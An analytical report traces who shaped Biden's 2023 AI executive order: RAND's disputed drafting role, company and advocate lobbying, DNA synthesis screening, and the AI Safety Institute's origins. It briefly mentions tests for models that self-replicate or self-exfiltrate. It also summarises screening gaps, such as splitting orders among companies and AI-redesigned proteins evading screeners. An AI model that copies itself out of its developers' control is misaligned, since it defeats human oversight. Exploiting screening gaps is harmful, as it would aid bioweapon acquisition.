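In December 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico followed his article on the funded network with *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. According to Cruz's letter, Bordelon reported that RAND's senior information scientist (the title Alstott held) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. If this is accurate, RAND did far more than testify in public.

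VentureBeat and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) repeated the main claim, but both relied on Politico, so they do not confirm it independently. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND's job was to research critical topics and share the results. According to Cruz, a spokesperson also described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz regarded this as an attempt to play down RAND's role, but even that description means RAND advised the White House on parts of the order before Biden signed it. It is still disputed whether RAND also provided finished language and how much of it remained in the final order.

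In October 2023, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He said this before the order appeared, so he wasn't attaching RAND's name to it afterwards. But the head of a research institute has good reason to tell his staff that their work matters, and "informed" could mean anything from officials reading a memo to officials copying a paragraph. Cruz's letter describes this as an open admission that RAND "assisted the White House in drafting", which is stronger than the words the Examiner quotes.

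The accusation also concerns funding. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy in October 2023, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. VentureBeat, citing Politico, put the foundation's support for RAND that year at more than $15 million. The October gift came too late to pay for the testimony, which ran from March to September, but it may show that the foundation liked RAND's work. RAND is also a contractor that runs four federally funded research centres, so officials would have had reasons to consult it even without Open Philanthropy's money.

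### The order as the White House described it

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the work inside the White House. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* describes how Biden and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, put Reed in charge of AI strategy, and how Reed worried in spring 2023 that people were not alarmed enough. He invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and two colleagues to explain the dangers. Harris campaigns about both social media and AI and is not part of RAND. His visit suggests that several sources alarmed Reed, but because Harris is also an advocate, Reed's process is a poor guide to what would have happened without any advocates.

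Buchanan gave the fullest account from inside the government in an interview at CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He presented the order as a more concrete version of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House science office published before ChatGPT's release. He said the order covered health care, hiring, housing and public safety, with "some national security, but not a ton". He did not mention RAND in the interview.

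The text supports his description of the order as broad. Biden set out eight aims, and only the first is mainly about the safety and security of AI systems. The others include support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and the government's own use of AI. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government.

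The frontier rules took up little of the 36-page order. By a rough page count, the reporting rules and their thresholds fill less than one page, or under 3%. All of section 4.2, including the cloud provisions, fills about two and a half pages, or 7%. Adding the definition of a dual-use model and the instructions to NIST on testing brings the total to roughly 10%.

This makes it hard to believe that safety advocates wrote the whole order. But section 4.2 was more important than its length suggests, because it placed a direct legal duty on AI companies, while most of the order gave tasks to agencies. It was probably the page safety advocates wanted most.

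### What would have happened without RAND

The administration was almost certain to issue some kind of executive order on AI. It had already published the Blueprint, NIST had a risk management framework, and the president had assigned a senior aide to produce a strategy. None of these steps depended on RAND's 2023 proposals.

A lawyer at Commerce could also have found the legal authority to require reporting without reading Matheny's testimony, once somebody had decided that the government needed the information. The Defense Production Act lets the president require information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what American industry can supply for defence. According to the proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024), an earlier executive order had delegated this power to Commerce, which had passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau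 already had regulations on industrial surveys.

Using the Act required an argument about defence. The bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software would build large models into their products, so the government had to know whether the models were available, reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such models to make weapons. This reasoning explains how the rule satisfied the statute, but it does not show what the drafters cared about most. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, made the same point about export controls, saying that officials must give the reasons a law requires but need not list every other reason they have.

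Choosing to measure computing power took more specialised knowledge, which the White House also had. Buchanan told Allen that he had believed computing power was important for AI since before he joined the government. He had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that it mattered more than data. He and several colleagues acted on that belief in October 2022, when the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. By the time Matheny proposed reporting thresholds, the administration was already treating computing power as a means of controlling AI.

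Even without RAND's work in 2023, the order would probably have included some compulsory reporting on large models. A good argument against this judgement is that the White House had voluntary commitments from the leading companies and could have left reporting voluntary too. Trump's order of June 2026 took a similar approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of licensing. RAND probably had more effect on the details, above all the choice of 10^26, than on whether there were reporting rules at all.

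Compulsory reporting looks considerably less likely if one removes the whole network, including both Matheny and Buchanan. Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded. But Buchanan's published argument about computing power concerned national security and competition with China, so it is doubtful whether he counts as a safety advocate. Advocates get much more credit for section 4.2 if he is counted as one of them than if he is treated as an ordinary national security official.

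### What became of the reporting rules

Commerce met its first deadline, set at 90 days, two days early. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. According to Fox News, the White House then announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to "compel developers of the most powerful AI systems" to report. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey required companies to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model", in remarks carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

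A single survey could not keep doing that, so the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule on 9 September 2024 in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the threshold would have to file seven more quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. Agency staff also extended the order themselves by adding a category of information that is not in section 4.2, covering anything else relevant to a model's safety or to national security risks.

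The Institute for Law & AI noted that the rule would carry civil and criminal penalties, unlike the companies' voluntary promises. Based on the public comments, it thought a court challenge was unlikely and expected the requirements to last unless the next administration dropped them. Comments closed on 11 October 2024. Trump revoked the order just over three months later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) is still listed only as a proposed rule.

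Buchanan told CSIS in December 2024 that the administration had completed all of the order's tasks on time. For section 4.2, that is fair with respect to the survey, which the bureau used to collect information from companies, but the lasting reporting system never took effect. The bureau treats survey answers as confidential, and there is no public record of whether any company reported a model above 10^26 operations. If Alstott was right about the size of existing systems, no model had reached that level when Biden signed the order, and the early answers probably concerned plans and security measures. State legislators later copied the threshold.

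### Records that would settle who wrote it

Dated drafts of section 4.2 would be the most useful evidence, especially the earliest ones containing the figures 10^26 and 10^23. If 10^26 appeared in a White House draft before Matheny's testimony of 22 June 2023, the figure could not have come from his testimony, though it could have come from private advice from RAND. If it first appeared in a file that Alstott or a colleague had sent, that would largely confirm Politico's account. Emails between RAND and the offices of Reed and Buchanan would show who asked for the drafts and what officials changed.

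In a September 2024 letter, Cruz asked RAND to explain by 27 September its role in the order in detail, and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He did not specifically ask for the drafts, which would have been more informative than a list of names.

The Commerce Department's legal memos on the Defense Production Act could show whether its lawyers had suggested using the Act before April 2023 or took up the idea after Matheny's testimony. The public can request those records under the Freedom of Information Act. That law does not cover RAND, which is a private body, and the public cannot use it to request the Biden White House's files until January 2030, five years after Biden left office.

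## Company executives or independent advocates in 2023

AI companies and their critics spent the seven months before the executive order trying to persuade the White House. The leading companies' executives met Biden's team in May, and in July they agreed to the voluntary commitments that the order built on. Safety advocates had published their demands before the May meeting, so either group could claim, based on timing alone, to have influenced the order.

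### March to October, in order

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show Biden what was coming in AI, according to *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024). Levy thinks Biden's executive order on AI followed "because ChatGPT had stunned the world", which supports the view that events prompted it.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which the institute dates 22 March, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The press took it up about a week later, and Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, when it had just over 1,100 signatures.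 On 12 April the institute added a paper with seven requests to governments.

On 4 May, four chief executives met administration officials at the White House: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House (2023) lists ten officials at the meeting, led by Vice President Kamala Harris and including Bruce Reed, and says that Biden "dropped by". The discussion covered transparency, the evaluation of AI systems, and security.

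Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. He suggested combining licensing and testing for models above a capability threshold, according to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. When Senator John Kennedy asked what he would do first, Altman said he would "form a new agency" that could grant and revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself". Six days later, OpenAI called for an international body with powers to inspect and audit the most capable systems, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

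On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opened by naming the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Altman.

Biden met eight outside experts in San Francisco on 20 June, according to Gangitano (2023), in *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023*. They included Tristan Harris, whom Reed had already invited to explain the dangers of AI. The list of people in the room includes Governor Newsom but not Reed, who was travelling with Biden that day. Most of the guests do not fit the definition of a safety advocate. MeriTalk's *Biden preps to develop decisive actions on AI* describes the group as including people outspoken on jobs, children and bias. Besides meeting these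 critics, Biden had attended a fundraiser the day before co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023).

PBS's *Biden delivers remarks on artificial intelligence's risks and opportunities* reported that day that the administration already wanted promises from companies. Seven companies made them on 21 July and eight more on 12 September. On 25 October the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for licensing. Biden reviewed the finished order with his aides the next day, so the letter almost certainly came too late to affect it.

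### What the companies promised

The seven companies in July were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. test models for dangerous abilities, using outside experts as well as staff;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect unreleased model weights;
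4. reward outsiders who find weaknesses;
5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what new models can and can't do;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The testing commitment was the most specific. It covered biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems, bias, and a model's ability to copy itself.

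Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. OpenAI therefore had no new duty to test the product that had caused much of the alarm. The text set no penalties and put nobody in charge of checking compliance. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect.

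Tech Newsday's *AI companies pledge to make AI systems more trustworthy* (2023) lists the September group as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For these companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the test for which new models were covered, comparing them with each company's own most advanced model. Under the July wording, a company well behind OpenAI could have released new models for years without being committed to testing them.

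### Requests and results

| Subject | Companies | Future of Life Institute | Government by the end of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | OpenAI: testing above a capability threshold. IBM: impact assessments for risky uses | Outside audits and certification before release | Voluntary tests with outside experts; the order made companies share results |
| Security | Asked for a White House meeting on cyber threats | Measures to prevent and track leaked models | Voluntary protection of weights; compulsory reports on it |
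| Reporting | IBM: companies should show how risky systems perform in tests | Government monitoring of large-scale computing; records of incidents | Voluntary public reports; compulsory reports to Commerce |
| Licensing | OpenAI in favour; IBM and Anthropic against | In favour | None |
| Pause | Stability AI's chief executive in favour | At least six months | None |
| Liability | Absent from Altman's opening statement | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI | None |

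The Future of Life Institute's requests come mainly from its April paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Testing, security and reporting appear in all three columns, but the government's version was usually closer to what companies could easily accept. The institute wanted accredited auditors to certify a model before its release. The companies agreed to let outside experts look for faults but kept the decision about release for themselves. The institute also wanted companies to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power, while the order only required them to report the computing power.

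OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute both asked for licensing and did not get it, while Anthropic and IBM would have been content to see it fail. Liability was a clearer loss for the advocates. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired Altman's hearing, said there that AI companies should be liable for harm, but he did not specify strict liability. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), later left the question to "courts, agencies, and legislatures."

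A licensing agency, a new liability rule and a binding pause would probably all have needed an act of Congress, so Biden could have wanted all three and still signed much the same executive order. Their absence from the order is therefore weak evidence about who had more influence in the White House.

The October order covers reporting planned training runs, declaring computing clusters and checking cloud customers, none of which companies had offered in their July commitments. Policy specialists had been asking for rules of this kind. On 20 July the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied to a federal request for comments by proposing thresholds for frontier models, tracking of data centres and checks on customers who use large amounts of computing power (CNAS 2023). So the executives' bargain cannot explain the part of the order that safety advocates probably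 valued most.

### People on both sides

Much of the difficulty in separating the two groups' influence is that they had borrowed from each other before 2023. The pause letter quoted an OpenAI statement that independent review "at some point" might be important before training future systems, and said that point had come. A footnote in the institute's April paper refers readers to a detailed plan for government monitoring of computing power, dated August 2022, eight months before Jason Matheny of RAND suggested reporting thresholds to the Senate. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and several Anthropic staff members drafted the plan.

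The extinction statement further mixed company executives with independent advocates. All four companies at the May meeting had a senior signatory within a month, although only two of the chief executives who attended signed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, along with Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Companies did not have to support the statement to join the July deal. Amazon and Meta both made the voluntary commitments, although CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon among the signatories and Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, did not sign.

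Policy research also involved people with ties to AI companies and to advocacy groups. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) had 24 authors, one of whom worked on it as a contractor for OpenAI. Another, the economist Anton Korinek, had designed the AI agency that the Future of Life Institute recommended in April. By October, Open Philanthropy was paying for a fellow in Blumenthal's office who had come straight from OpenAI, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

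This means that matching a phrase to an organisation, which works fairly well for a bill with one sponsor, works badly here. It does not show that anyone acted in bad faith. SecurityWeek (2023) reported that Altman told the Senate an agency should block models able to "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", a worry common among safety researchers. Two months later, a test for self-replication appeared in the commitments. OpenAI may have brought the test into the talks, but that would not show that the idea originated with OpenAI.

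### Counting Anthropic both ways

Anthropic sells AI products, but its leaders also say they fear catastrophic harm from AI. How much of the influence on policy in 2023 one credits to company executives rather than independent advocates depends somewhat on which of these facts one gives more weight.

If Anthropic counts as a company, then all four guests on 4 May and all seven signatories in July came from industry, and industry staff helped write the monitoring plan that the Future of Life Institute recommended. In that case, independent advocates contributed two public statements and a list of requests that governments adopted in weakened form. They could still claim to have changed the climate around the talks, but the influence of company executives explains the commitments themselves very well.

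If Anthropic counts as a safety advocate, then an advocate's chief executive went to the White House in early May, weeks before the extinction statement, and advocates helped shape the July text. The 2022 plan for monitoring computing power was also largely advocates' work by that definition. But so defined, advocates disagreed with one another on licensing, because Anthropic's Jack Clark argued against what the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice wanted. Anthropic could also make commitments only for itself. The White House needed companies like Amazon and Meta for an industry-wide agreement, and the most reluctant signatory probably set the limits of that agreement.

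Reclassifying Anthropic therefore changes who gets credit for monitoring computing power and perhaps for some of the tests, but it doesn't turn the pause or strict liability into successes. For the commitments, Anthropic seems better classed as a company, because it took on the same duties as its competitors and had the same exemption for its existing model. The 2022 plan is harder to assign and is probably best described as joint work.

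### Access or respectability

One can argue that the executives' access was decisive in 2023. The three topics of the 4 May meeting reappear in the July commitments as public reports, testing and protection of weights. After the meeting, the companies asked for another on cybersecurity, and the White House arranged it, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The exemption for existing models is also the kind of term a company would want. But the record of the May meeting doesn't show who chose the topics. Officials may have set the agenda, and the April paper had already covered similar topics.

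The other argument is that advocates had first made AI risk a respectable concern. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute claimed that its letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed White House meetings among the events that followed. The pause letter could have had this effect, since it was in the news five weeks before the executives' visit, but the extinction statement appeared too late to influence either that visit or Altman's testimony. The executives' signatures also helped make that statement newsworthy, so some of the respectability came from the companies.

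Officials gave a different account of what persuaded Biden. Reed told Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and hearing about voice cloning that needs three seconds of speech. Reed and Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film together in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden saying that the government could not move at its normal pace, and Biden thought the government had responded too late to social media. Boak and O'Brien quote neither man crediting the pause letter, the extinction statement or any chief executive. They report significant pressure from labour and civil rights groups, which wanted the policy to address harms already happening.

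These recollections are biased, since aides like to show a president reaching his own conclusions. But they fit the provision on labelling AI-generated content well. Boak and O'Brien trace the priority Biden gave it to his worry about false images, an explanation that doesn't depend on lobbying.

Barack Obama, who was neither an AI executive nor a safety advocate, may also have mattered. Aides cited in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) said he helped draft the policy. TheBlaze, relaying NBC News, reported that he also helped lay the groundwork for companies to join the commitments.

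The access argument is strongest for the commitments, because a voluntary agreement required the companies' consent. It is much weaker for the order, because the White House could write it without them and used it to seek information they had not offered in July. The pause letter may have made officials more willing to discuss extreme risks in public. But Biden would very likely have met the chief executives that spring without it, because ChatGPT was already in use across the country and his science adviser was demonstrating AI in the Oval Office.

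## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Executive Order 14110 also had several paragraphs on synthetic DNA. Scientists, DNA companies and health officials had been working on that subject for almost two decades, far longer than anyone had been proposing reporting rules for large AI models. The DNA paragraphs are therefore a good test of the events account, which holds that much of the policy would have come anyway.

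### How a company checks an order

Laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence as text to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that screen orders begin by comparing each one with sequences linked to pathogens and toxins. If a company finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

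*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a RAND history (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), describes the screening method that the government recommended in 2010. The company searches GenBank, a public database, for the closest match to each stretch of 200 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) in an order. If that match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, and nothing harmless matches equally well, a person has to follow up. The company also translates each stretch into protein in all six possible ways, because different DNA can encode the same protein. The follow-up requires expensive experts, whose share of the cost has grown as DNA has become cheaper.

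In a 2024 test of screening that Epstein and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA that a skilled person could have used to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. The industry's main consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The federal government can require every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen orders, or it can make buying only from companies that screen a condition of research grants. Under the second approach, companies can choose not to screen, but they lose customers who have federal grants. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, argued that this would give companies "a strong incentive" to screen, because federal grantees and contractors made up so much of the American market.

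### Voluntary guidance from 2010 to 2023

In June 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome and had it sent to a house in London. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended common screening standards and proposed tying federal funding to the use of companies that met them. Biden ordered such a funding condition almost 17 years later.

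Officials chose voluntary guidance, which an interagency group that first met in 2007 preferred because agencies could update it easily and it needed no new regulator. Industry was writing its own rules at the same time. On 19 November 2009, five companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and a shared screening protocol. Eight days later, the government published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), which aimed to stop "individuals with ill intent" from using commercial DNA to obtain dangerous agents. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the final version in October 2010.

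The government was slow to revise it. The White House science office began a review in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, but the review stalled. HHS started again in August 2020, published a draft in April 2022 and finished in October 2023. The new guidance was still voluntary, but it shortened the stretch of sequence to be checked from 200 letters to 50 and added RNA, single-stranded DNA and benchtop synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. HHS published the draft seven months before ChatGPT came out, so alarm about chatbots cannot have prompted the revision.

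### What changed in 2023 and 2024

Section 4.4(b) of the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made screening a condition of federal money for life-science research. The order also brought AI into federal screening policy, warning that it could "substantially" increase the risk that someone would misuse synthetic DNA.

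The warning was a forecast. Epstein and colleagues cite an experiment from October 2025, two years after the order. In it, researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign proteins so that some screening tools missed them. They also helped develop a software patch, which caught all but 3% of the dangerous orders in a second attempt.

In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) carried out the order's main instruction by publishing its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Companies would declare for themselves that they met the framework, and federally funded researchers would have to buy from those that did. After scientists and companies commented on the April draft, OSTP narrowed the definition of a dangerous sequence in September. The draft covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin, while the final version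 covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

The table compares what agencies did with the deadlines in Biden's order and in Trump's May 2025 order, which replaced the framework.

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | 27 April 2024, a Saturday | Published on Monday 29 April |
| Standards body (NIST) to begin work with industry | 27 April 2024 | Began in February 2024, but had no finished standards by January 2025 |
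| Funding agencies to adopt the condition | 26 October 2024 | Start date of 26 April 2025 |
| Department of Homeland Security to design stress tests of screening | 26 October 2024 | Not done by January 2025 |
| Trump's replacement policy | August 2025 | Published on 5 November 2026 |
| Trump's strategy for buyers without federal funding | November 2025 | Not published by June 2026 |

The administration missed the deadline for the stress tests, although Buchanan claimed it had finished all of the order's tasks on time. Without those tests or a finished way to check companies' claims, the framework relied on companies to describe their own screening honestly.

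### Who had proposed it

Like the advisory board and the Venter Institute, some state lawmakers wanted a condition on public money. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required anyone receiving state resources to buy from certified companies. Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security testified for it, but it never reached a floor vote. In August 2022, California told its State University system to write purchasing rules that favored companies with safeguards.

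Representative Anna Eshoo also made the link to AI. On 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, she wrote to the national security adviser and the White House science office, urging them to address biosecurity risks from AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) includes the letter in a list of government actions. The letter shows that the idea had reached the science office, which later wrote the framework, but it doesn't show who had suggested the idea to Eshoo.

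Open Philanthropy had funded the Johns Hopkins centre since 2017, so one of its grantees was promoting screening before Eshoo wrote her letter. The documents connecting two other grantees, RAND and CSET, with the order's DNA rules are later. RAND's Jeff Alstott included DNA synthesis in his recommendations to senators in September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists a CSET paper dated 16 November 2023, about two weeks after the order. RAND and CSET are very unlikely to have invented the policy, since the funding condition dates from 2006, but that doesn't rule out their having helped get it into the order. The DNA paragraphs are in section 4, so if RAND did supply drafts for that section, as Politico reported, it may have helped get an old proposal adopted.

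Most of the people who developed the proposal do not count as AI safety advocates. HHS officials ran the revision as part of their ordinary work on public health emergencies. The Venter Institute and the Johns Hopkins centre worried about engineered pathogens well before AI entered the discussion. The Johns Hopkins centre shares a funder with the AI safety movement, but that does not mean it wants screening mainly because it fears advanced AI.

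### The replacement and the bills in Congress

Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 left it unclear whether the DNA framework was still in force. The funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which called for a new policy with stronger enforcement. ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS, says on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies will "revise or replace" the framework, but Epstein and colleagues treat it as already rescinded.

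Researchers told Epstein and colleagues they were unsure which rules applied. The confusion lasted until at least 2 October 2026, when Ram (2026) was still warning companies in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* about a stage of the 2024 framework due on 13 October.

The administration did not renounce the policy during this time, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for screening. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works mainly on AI, advised the White House on the replacement. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged officials to ask Congress early for authority over buyers without federal funding. But the August and November deadlines passed, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says that biosecurity "largely fell off their radar".

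The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, it is stricter than the 2024 framework in several ways:

- Suppliers must run every order of 50 letters or more through a screener that NIST has verified, so their own word is no longer enough.
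- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with a limited exception for offline use.
- Violations can end a researcher's funding at once and bar the researcher from federal money for up to five years.

The policy will be phased in and take full effect in October 2027. It still covers only buyers who receive federal funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes other weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists behind the 2024 test, said that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different companies. Gronvall noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not those already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work.

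Only Congress can close the largest gap. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require DNA companies to screen orders, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A narrower House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither bill had become law by early December, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative has already turned to the Congress that begins in January 2027.

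### Was the policy already on its way?

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 between 2022 and January 2026. Their count overstates the change because it weights letters and reports the same as executive orders and omits HHS's 2020 request for comments, 2022 draft guidance and 2023 final guidance. Six of the 18 actions, including two bills from July 2023, came before Biden's order, so activity was already rising before the order, though it rose further afterwards.

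HHS took more than three years to go from a request for comments to finished voluntary guidance. The White House issued a framework with a funding condition six months after the executive order, although officials had passed over that condition since 2006.

The events account is therefore right about the 2023 guidance, which would almost certainly have appeared without safety advocates. It is weaker on the funding condition, since nothing in the 17-year record suggests that HHS was about to impose one. The bills of 2023 and California's law make it likely that someone would have done so eventually, but it could easily have taken several more years. A presidential order on AI with fixed deadlines sped this up, and safety advocates share the credit to whatever extent they helped bring about the order and its biology section. Much of the time gained was then lost, because Trump ordered a replacement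 when the condition had barely reached its start date.

The new policy kept the main features of the old one, including the funding condition and the 50-letter threshold. They survived under a president who had revoked the order behind the old policy, which is good evidence that support extended well beyond Biden's staff and their advisers. That support had become broad by June 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from that month signed by DNA manufacturers, security experts of both parties and the heads of four AI companies. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* names Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among the signatories.

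These supporters had different reasons. Gammack, whose company makes DNA, complains that competitors who skip screening can win the orders that careful companies turn away. Larger firms may also gain if smaller ones struggle with the cost of screening, a risk that Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge even though they favour the policy. AI companies can support it without bearing much of the burden, which, as ChinaTalk points out, falls mainly on DNA companies. Trump's order grew out of concern about dangerous biological research, which Republicans could act on without accepting the AI safety movement's beliefs.

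Such support helps explain why the Trump administration replaced the framework instead of dropping it. It is much weaker evidence of who caused the change in 2023, because a government can keep a policy for reasons unrelated to its adoption. Much of the support is also older than the rule. By 2015 most DNA companies already screened voluntarily, and a respected institute had made the case for a funding condition, yet no administration acted on it for another eight years. The same order also made reports on large AI models compulsory. No industry was asking for those reports, they had no comparable history in government, and the Trump administration did not bring them back.

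## The AI Safety Institute and its recasting in 2025

The Trump administration let the compulsory reports on large models lapse, but it kept the government office that tests those models. The Commerce Department announced the office, the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. The office has since been renamed twice and lost two directors in a single year, and its annual appropriation has stayed at about $10 million. It was still evaluating models in autumn 2026.

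### How it began

Section 4.1 of Biden's order does not mention an institute, although people often credit the order with creating the AI Safety Institute. In that section, the Executive Office of the President told NIST to write its testing guidelines, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities and help provide places to run tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the institute "not a direct output" of the order, because Commerce had created it under powers it already held. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), fits that description, presenting the institute as a way to support the work that the order had assigned to the department.

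This meant that the institute survived when Trump revoked the order, but it had little legal protection. The Center for AI Policy, a safety group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that Commerce could change or abolish the institute by an internal decision, because Congress had never written its duties into law.

NIST's earlier work is one possible origin of the institute. The agency had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and the order asked for a companion to it covering generative AI. This explains why Commerce put the institute inside NIST and gave it work on standards, but not the testing of advanced models for dangers that might never appear, which was new to the agency. The order had also told the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether AI models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats, so some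 federal testing was likely even without the institute.

Britain's AI Safety Institute best explains the American institute's name and timing. The British government had announced its institute days earlier, and American officials announced theirs while visiting for Britain's AI safety summit. Vice President Harris made the announcement in a speech in London, according to MeriTalk. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the summit that the American institute would partner with the British one, Rappler reported. If Anton Leicht is right that safety advocates helped persuade Rishi Sunak to found the British institute, they deserve some indirect credit for the American one.

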